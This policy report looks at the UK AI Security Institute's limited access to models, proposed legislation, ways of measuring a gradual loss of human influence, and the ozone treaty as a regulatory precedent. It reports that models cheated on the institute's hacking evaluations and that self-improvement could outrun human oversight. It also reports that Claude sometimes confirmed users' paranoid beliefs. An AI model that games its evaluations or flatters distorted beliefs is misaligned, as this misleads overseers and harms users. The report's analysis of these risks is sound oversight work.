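The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But the institute can usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when nobody can recall the copies.

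Voluntary access also affects what the public learns. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had tested 22 models, which it did not name, in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do illicit tasks. Some attempts succeeded against every model. AISI had then published only two detailed evaluations. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital choosing between two of those models would learn only that both could fail. AISI has since published more often, with at least three posts between 21 and 23 July 2026.

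AISI's results reach ministers first because it is part of the government. Parliament depends on what AISI publishes, ministers' answers and what committees find out by asking.

### The access dispute of September 2026

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Fladgate describes the decision as a first for a major model, after two years in which most leading developers had cooperated. Just over two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get the next models from either company.

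The first accounts described this as Anthropic's choice, but that was probably only part of the reason. The Indian Express mentions later reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states flatly that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

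On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it isn't clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged the arrangement's weakness, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

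### Two findings from 2026 and what followed

AISI regularly measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, in a year they would complete tasks of nearly three hours at the older rate and more than five hours at the newer one.

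Ministers answered such concerns by pointing to the institute. On 28 April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence base on risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 20 May he listed AISI first among three things the government was doing to ensure responsible development (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). In both answers, an institute meant to inform decisions about new rules helped to justify not making any.

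The second finding concerned the tests themselves. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. This cheating resembles the reward hacking in the UN panel's brief. It makes a model's score a poor guide to its skill, and it means that the model will go outside the task as the testers conceived it. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since cheating on a test may do no harm, but the later one is much less reassuring.

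AISI reported its finding on the same day that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Parliament focused on the break-in. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Her letter, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), discusses the Hugging Face incident at length but doesn't mention AISI's finding.

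In his October speech, Narayan said AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for cyber policy on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

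Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told IT Pro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, so if an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it but the agent's developer might not.

### The November letter

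AISI's most prominent warning came in a letter from its two directors to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and AISI told Burnham that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

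The directors added that signs of self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Waiting for evidence could therefore mean acting too late, which makes this an acute case of the evidence dilemma.

Burnham responded within a day. He told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he announced:

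- a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair
- an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027
- an offer of AISI's expertise to other countries
- new international standards, which AISI will publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami

He didn't announce any new duty on developers, whom he asked to be transparent and responsible.

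The letter was not the only reason for this. Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. A cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, and Burnham believed the attackers had used AI. The same announcement mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services. The government can't have decided on that sum in response to a letter written the previous day.

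AISI also didn't control whether its warning became public. It published the letter because the Prime Minister asked it to. A prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private, much as the EU's AI Office can close an alert without publishing it.

### The promised UK bill

The Labour government that took office in 2024 had accepted the case for legislation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The government also promised to give AISI a statutory footing, to strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with developers rather than make it a regulator.

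In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) quotes a member who wanted a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on a draft AI bill. The member also liked the idea of a standing committee to anticipate problems with AI, modelled on the one that handles national emergencies.

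Pressure grew in mid-September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called the existing law "patchy and confused". According to Fladgate's summary of its report, the committee wanted a dedicated AI bill, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, prior approval for high-risk systems, a statutory footing for AISI and a separate independent oversight body. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

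On 18 November another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that the institute "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

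The government hadn't introduced a frontier AI bill by the start of December. The only legislation in Burnham's 30 November announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham told MPs that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late, but a bill in the next session might not become law much before then.

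By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so the MPs can expect a response on the ten gaps they identified by about mid-January 2027. The convention isn't law, and the government can reject everything in the report, but no similar convention covers warnings from AISI.

### The American accord

The United States chose to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. None of the terms AP described depends on the federal centre, although its staff already test models for the government.

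An outside auditor can't replace a government institute if lawmakers are supposed to act on the results, because auditors normally report to the company that hires them, while an institute reports to the government. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models. Such tests might find real faults, but they would leave out unreleased models, and the results would belong to two competitors.

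Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but doesn't think it is enough. He argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On 30 November he proposed that Congress require testing by government agencies or licensed outside firms. He also wants a legal power to stop a company from training or deploying a model if the model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

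Another of Amodei's proposals shows why promises are hard to rely on. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A company that waits three months alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so it has a reason to do less voluntarily than it would accept as a rule for everyone.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said that AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation may be "moat digging", or protecting themselves from competitors. Mandatory testing would cost a start-up proportionally more than it would cost Anthropic. But a rule that suits large companies may still be justified, and Amodei's plan would leave companies liable for harm even if they had passed every test.

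### Advice or powers

The main argument for keeping an institute purely technical is that companies will show more to a scientist than to an inspector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes this case for AISI and warns that turning it into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted partner. AISI might then lose cooperation such as its work on companies' internal monitors. An adviser can also move faster. AISI's letter became public a day after its date, whereas the EU's AI Office has two weeks just to decide what to do with an alert.

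Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that AISI can't compel companies to engage with it and has no powers to respond if it finds a serious risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had already argued in 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers.

The trust argument looks weaker after September 2026. AISI had no regulatory powers and had worked with Anthropic for years, yet it still didn't get Mythos 5.1. A request from the White House explains this better than the remote risk that AISI might one day become a regulator. But the same episode shows the limits of legal powers. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee's report acknowledges. A British law demanding the model would have left Anthropic to choose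 between obeying it and following the White House's request. Britain's leverage would have been its power to keep the model off the British market, which matters only as much as the company values British customers.

The committee proposes leaving AISI as it is and creating a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. This only partly answers the objection about trust, since companies would know that whatever they showed AISI could reach the regulator. But a legal right of access would make the government less dependent on their goodwill. Staffing may be the bigger practical problem. The committee stresses how much AISI's work depends on attracting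 talent, and a new regulator would recruit from the same small pool.

Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. If AISI concludes that a model's safeguards against helping with a biological weapon are too weak and the developer disagrees, the developer currently decides whether to release it. Under the committee's plan, a regulator could overrule the developer, and would then have to defend that decision if the delay turned out to be unnecessary.

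## Can experts notice a gradual loss of human influence in time?

The UK's AI Security Institute can measure the length of hacking tasks a model can complete on its own. No comparable measure exists for how much say people still have over their economy, culture and government, which gradual disempowerment would reduce. Experts have some of the data they would need to notice such a loss, but most of it measures how capable AI is or how many people use it, and both can rise without anyone losing influence.

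### What would experts have to observe?

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and they might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. Experts could in principle observe the loss of influence, but they would have to predict whether it is permanent. The best evidence of permanence would be indirect, such as a ministry that no longer employs anyone who could do its work without AI.

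The same analysis uses a number between 0 and 1 as shorthand for human agency. Nobody has measured that number, and anyone who tried would first have to decide whose influence counts, and which kinds. If a few hundred shareholders controlled the AI systems that ran most of a country's firms, two experts could agree on every fact and still score the country differently. One might give it a high score because humans were still in charge, and the other a low score because almost everyone else had lost influence.

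Adoption figures alone don't show whether people are losing influence. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that people who let AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, and that a powerful tool doesn't necessarily empower people who don't know how to use it. It suggests looking for more specific signs, such as people no longer being able to predict what a system will do, saying they feel disempowered, or approving its decisions without checking them.

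Researchers haven't yet agreed on where helpful delegation ends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even for military systems, the field still needs a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment. People's control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until they have ceded authority.

### Which indicators have data now?

Kulveit and colleagues proposed separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. These include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand it. The table compares four candidate indicators.

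| Indicator | A worrying change | Data now | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked delegation of decisions | Officials approve nearly everything a system recommends, including obvious mistakes | Very little | How carefully anyone reviews the recommendations |
| Labour's share of income | A lasting fall while the economy grows | Decades of national statistics | Whether AI caused the fall |
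| Public bodies' dependence on a few providers | Authorities couldn't do their work if one supplier withdrew | Market shares of the largest providers | Which authorities use which systems, and what they would do without them |
| AI influence on opinion | Public views move towards whatever a few companies' models argue | Good experiments | How often such conversations happen in ordinary life, and their combined effect |

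Unchecked delegation is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because the paperwork looks the same whether or not an official has thought about the case. The online post suggests testing the people who oversee an AI system by sending them examples they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. In DG Humana's invented housing office, where a clerk has 12 seconds for each name, a researcher could add 20 fictional applicants with plainly wrong rankings to a month's lists. Correcting 16 of them would show that the clerk's review is useful, but correcting only two would show that it adds almost nothing.

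A comment under the post warns that a test like this catches errors that are easy to define, but oversight also fails because of incentives inside an institution. The clerk might spot a mistake and leave it alone because she could be blamed for changing the ranking. A good result would therefore be only weak evidence that oversight works, though a bad one would be strong evidence of a problem.

Much of the evidence so far is anecdotal. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, compiled by a co-author of the original paper, reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The appointment is hard to interpret because Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online government services, and its new title doesn't show who makes the decisions. The housing office is the opposite case, since nothing there has officially changed.

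Diella also illustrates the third indicator, because the Albanian government built it with Microsoft on top of OpenAI's models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the three largest providers hold more than 60% of the world market in both cloud computing and access to the large models on which other firms build. Those figures don't measure how much any one customer depends on these providers. A government could list its own dependencies from its purchasing records, but it would also have to ask each authority how it would manage if the supplier withdrew.

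Labour's share of income has by far the best data, but experts would still struggle to interpret an early change. The UN panel cites research in which employment fell roughly 15% in relative terms among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It also warns about "AI washing", which includes companies blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. If labour's share fell by three percentage points over five years, economists would probably spend several years arguing about why. The panel wants national statistics offices to update their methods and get more data from AI developers, which might help economists settle the cause sooner.

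### How far can AI change people's opinions?

The fourth indicator has the strongest experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers published their methods and hypotheses for all four in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something neutral.

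The human persuaders included ordinary paid volunteers, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than the ordinary volunteers did, with the other two groups in between. The debaters had chosen the topics and done an average of eight hours of paid research.

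The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, answered in under a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

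In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had gone. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

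One conversation with a chatbot therefore has little lasting effect. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every day for years, which is the case that matters for a gradual loss of influence. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on an assigned topic, which people rarely do in ordinary life.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments could buy more of it than their rivals. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Experts could monitor the second more easily, because they could ask every leading model the same political questions each year and publish how the answers changed. The researchers also see possible benefits,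 such as better-informed citizens and small charities that can compete with larger ones.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, examines how AI affects people outside controlled experiments, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and one co-author worked at Anthropic at the time, and another co-author, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

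The researchers counted people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't authentically their own, or their actions went against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

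Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. In a typical example, the AI confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were plotting against them. Signs that a user's picture of reality had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it.

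The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An expert who looked only at the most common uses of AI would miss most of the problem.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but they couldn't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

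Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes complaints a less reliable way to detect disempowerment, because people may be satisfied while they are losing their own judgement. Only users who had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings.

This is the closest experts have to a record of people's influence over time, but it covers one company's product and one conversation at a time, so it can't follow the same person from month to month. The definition also leaves out most loss of skill, unless people need the skill to understand the world or act on their values. The housing clerk would probably never appear in such data, because she doesn't use a chatbot. Sharma and his co-authors have published their prompts and rating scheme, so other companies could repeat the analysis, but the UN panel notes that there is still no common standard for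 studying usage without invading privacy.

### Dangerous models and diffuse losses

Testing works well when the danger lies in one model. An institute gives the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and sees whether it succeeds. If it does, a regulator knows which company to contact. Persuasion partly fits this pattern, because researchers can measure how persuasive each model is before its release, though they don't always agree on what makes a model persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made only a small difference.

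A diffuse loss has no such product behind it. Suppose officials properly check 90% of benefit decisions today, and that this share falls by six percentage points a year, to 30% after ten years. Every model they use might pass every safety test, because the change is in the officials' habits. Experts who measured the share each year would probably see the trend by the third or fourth year. Experts who began in the eighth year would find a low number but have no earlier figures to compare it with. Nobody can collect those figures afterwards, so not measuring now limits what experts can prove later.

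Specialists disagree about how far developers are to blame for the loss of human agency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes this loss among its risks. One expert raised the rating of general-purpose AI developers from highly to primarily responsible, because their design choices determine how much human autonomy survives. If that is right, inspecting the model would reveal much of the problem. Another expert imagined the three largest AI companies gathering vast amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. In that case, an inspector who examined only one of the companies might find nothing alarming, because the harm comes from their actions combined.

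Slow changes also have to compete with emergencies for attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue and representatives approve what algorithms recommend, while governments keep turning to the latest visible crisis. This scenario, set around 2049, is speculative and isn't evidence about today. Still, the UN panel's choice of subject for its first brief fits the pattern of focusing on visible crises.

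### Is there a process to detect?

Some critics doubt that a slide towards disempowerment would meet no resistance. Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and none that slows or reverses the process. He expects people to organise, quarrel and push back, as they have with earlier technologies, so that events take different paths or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that an invention is like an open door, and people still decide whether to walk through it.

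If Jedlička is right, strikes, boycotts and political campaigns against AI belong among the indicators, because their absence would be a worrying sign. His argument is weaker where people don't notice a loss or don't mind it. Many users in the Claude study liked the conversations that put their judgement at risk, and applicants for housing may never learn that nobody read their file. An early stage could also be under way even if he is right that the process won't run to completion.

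He raises a further difficulty for expert warnings. People respond to what they believe is happening, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. A public warning about disempowerment might likewise provoke a reaction that prevents it, and the experts would then seem to have been wrong.

Experts may also struggle to tell whether AI is the cause. Large companies and wealthy people had outsized influence long before chatbots, so a measure of concentrated power could rise for reasons other than AI. Comparing places that adopt AI quickly with similar places that adopt it slowly would help, but this takes years.

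A gradual loss of human influence may be measurable even though the idea is vague, since researchers already measure democracy, which people define in just as many ways. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to a dataset on over 600 attributes of political life in 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789. Keeping the attributes separate lets readers who care about different things use the same data. The nearest equivalent for AI, the public website *Tracking AI Influence*, is far more modest. It aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. A democracy index might also miss a loss of human influence to AI, since elections and courts could keep working while officials approved whatever the software proposed.

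### How well have experts forecast AI so far?

AI experts have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a 2025 study in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on the standard tests MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The institute's newer survey again produced low median forecasts for a difficult programming test. But the top quarter of superforecasters expected the best systems to reach at least 60% on that test by 2030, a view that a panel would leave out if it reported only its median forecast.

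The errors don't always run in the same direction. In December 2024 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for the end of 2025, and later found them somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. One person's results over one year can't overturn a pattern, but they suggest that forecasting what AI can do and forecasting its effect on the economy are separate skills.

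The survey that blogger answered had five questions about test scores, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public attention to AI. None was about who makes decisions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey helps track a view of the future in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities surge. So even the best forecasting records are on a different subject, and nobody yet knows who is good at predicting a loss of human influence.

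The Forecasting Research Institute's method could help. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked its long-running panel in 2025 what AI would do to human society by 2040, then asked again in 2026. Asking a panel repeatedly about unchecked decisions or reliance on suppliers would at least show whether informed opinion was shifting.

### Why expert committees may understate a danger

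The evidence dilemma is worse for a gradual loss of human influence than for a dangerous model, such as one that can hack hospitals. Waiting for proof delays action in both cases, but if people are losing influence, they will also have less power to demand a remedy by the time the proof arrives.

Committees that work by consensus may add to the delay. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found that climate scientists had more often underestimated than exaggerated several effects of global warming, particularly in the assessments of the UN's climate panel. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they hold dramatic findings to a higher standard than mild ones.

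The evidence is mixed. Brysse and colleagues themselves noted some cases of overprediction. The UN climate panel's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the panel later withdrew. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared older forecasts of global temperature with what happened and found most of them accurate. Caution therefore seems to have affected some findings, such as those about ice sheets, more than others.

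The comparison with AI has a further weakness, because climate scientists had long temperature records and an AI panel has no record of human influence. A cautious climate committee might report too small a number, but an AI panel might leave the subject out altogether. The UN panel already includes only findings with broad agreement, so a new and disputed process is unlikely to qualify early.

The EU panel doesn't need consensus to issue an alert, but its majority rule creates a similar hurdle. Suppose 15 of its 60 members specialise in how institutions come to depend on AI, and 12 of them are convinced that something is wrong. An alert needs 31 votes, so 19 of the other 45 members (42%) would have to join them. If ten of those 45 didn't vote, the specialists would need 19 of the remaining 35, which is more than half. If only eight specialists were convinced, they would need 23 of the 45.

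Panel members from other fields could look at the logs of a hacking incident, but to judge a gradual loss of human influence, they would have to trust statistics from a discipline they don't know. Many careful scientists would abstain, which would make 31 votes even harder to reach.

### How often would a warning be right?

Even good experts would raise many false alarms about a rare problem. Suppose they examine 20 suspected ways that people are losing influence, and only two are real. They catch 70% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The table shows the average result.

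| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Experts don't warn | 0.6 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Only about 44% of the warnings (1.4 of every 3.2) are right. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many of the suspicions are real, which nobody knows. If six of the 20 were real, 75% of the warnings would be right.

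More cautious experts would look more reliable. If they demanded stronger proof, they might catch only 40% of real problems but wrongly flag just 2% of the other cases, and about 69% of their warnings would then be right. Nobody would notice the 60% of problems they missed, because a missed problem leaves no failed warning behind. A committee that leans toward less alarming conclusions can build an excellent reputation this way.

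A second opinion also makes warnings more reliable. If another group with the same skills checked each warning independently, about 84% of the warnings that passed both checks would be right, but only 49% of the real problems would pass both. This assumes that the second group doesn't repeat the first group's mistakes, so agreement between overlapping bodies, such as the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, would be weaker evidence.

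How accurate a warning must be depends on the proposed response. A warning that is probably wrong could still justify running the fictional-applicant test in a few hundred public offices, though it would be a poor reason to ban a product that works well for most people. The test would cost little and would show how carefully officials check AI recommendations now, while there is still time to record a baseline.

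## What happened when other fields tied rule changes to expert findings?

None of the expert bodies on AI can oblige a government to change a rule. In other fields, governments have attached obligations to expert findings, notably on the ozone layer, financial crises, American air pollution and outbreaks of disease. Each of these four arrangements puts a different obligation on whoever receives the finding, and each has run long enough to have failures as well as successes.

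### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1987 governments agreed in the *Montreal Protocol* to limit these chemicals.

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties (the countries that have joined) to assess their controls at least every four years. Expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics report to them before each assessment. Under Article 2, the parties "may decide" to make further cuts based on that assessment. The treaty's secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can adopt a proposal as a last resort.

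The parties therefore have to review the evidence by a fixed date, but they don't have to act on it, so this is only a partial trigger. Under this treaty, a vote to act is unusually binding. According to the clause in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, such a decision, called an adjustment, binds every party. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. No parliament has to ratify it, and a country that voted against it must comply or leave the treaty.

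The parties made the voting rule fairer in 1990. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured rich countries. The amended text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), instead requires a majority of the developing countries that get special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

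The treaty also gives everyone the same unit. Each controlled chemical has an ozone depleting potential, which is its effect on ozone compared with the same mass of CFC-11, a common CFC. A country's consumption is

$$C = \sum_i m_i \, p_i$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of chemical $i$ in tonnes and $p_i$ is its potential. For example, 100 tonnes of halon-1301, a firefighting gas with a potential of 10, count as 1,000 tonnes. The same mass of HCFC-22, a CFC substitute with a potential of 0.055, counts as 5.5. If scientists revise their estimate for a chemical, the parties can change its potential by adjustment, and every country's total changes with it.

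In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed only to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. At their London meeting, they adopted deeper cuts based on the expert assessments and agreed to end CFC consumption in industrialised countries by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates the decision to 29 June 1990 and its entry into force to 7 March 1991. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end date forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes that decision, which took effect in September 1993, as binding on all parties.

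Some adjustments were small. In Vienna in December 1995, the parties lowered the share of a country's 1989 CFC consumption that it could add to its HCFC allowance from 3.1 to 2.8 percent, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. A country that had consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989 lost 300 weighted tonnes of its allowance, equivalent to about 5,450 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. The change came into force on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*.

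The quick procedure covers only chemicals that are already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, don't harm ozone but warm the climate. The parties agreed to add them in October 2016, the amendment came into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can add a high-risk use by itself but needs new legislation to add an area.

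The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and would probably recover by around mid-century.

### The part played by substitutes

Many scholars of environmental treaties give the procedure little credit for this. They point out that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest could also sell the replacements. A ban moved their customers to newer, often more expensive products. DuPont, the biggest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, when the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and argued that the United States backed the ozone treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay.

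The parties to the treaty tightened limits on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, through the same adjustment procedure they had used for CFCs, although methyl bromide was harder to replace. They set 2005 as the end date for industrialised countries but allowed exemptions for critical uses, and American strawberry and tomato growers argued that they had no adequate alternative. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Consumption did eventually fall, but far more slowly than the 2005 end date implied.

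Not all the substitutes for CFCs were ready in 1987, though. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, gives much of the credit to its technology panels, on which engineers from industries that used CFCs worked out which uses they could give up and spread the methods to other firms. Each assessment then showed that deeper cuts were feasible.

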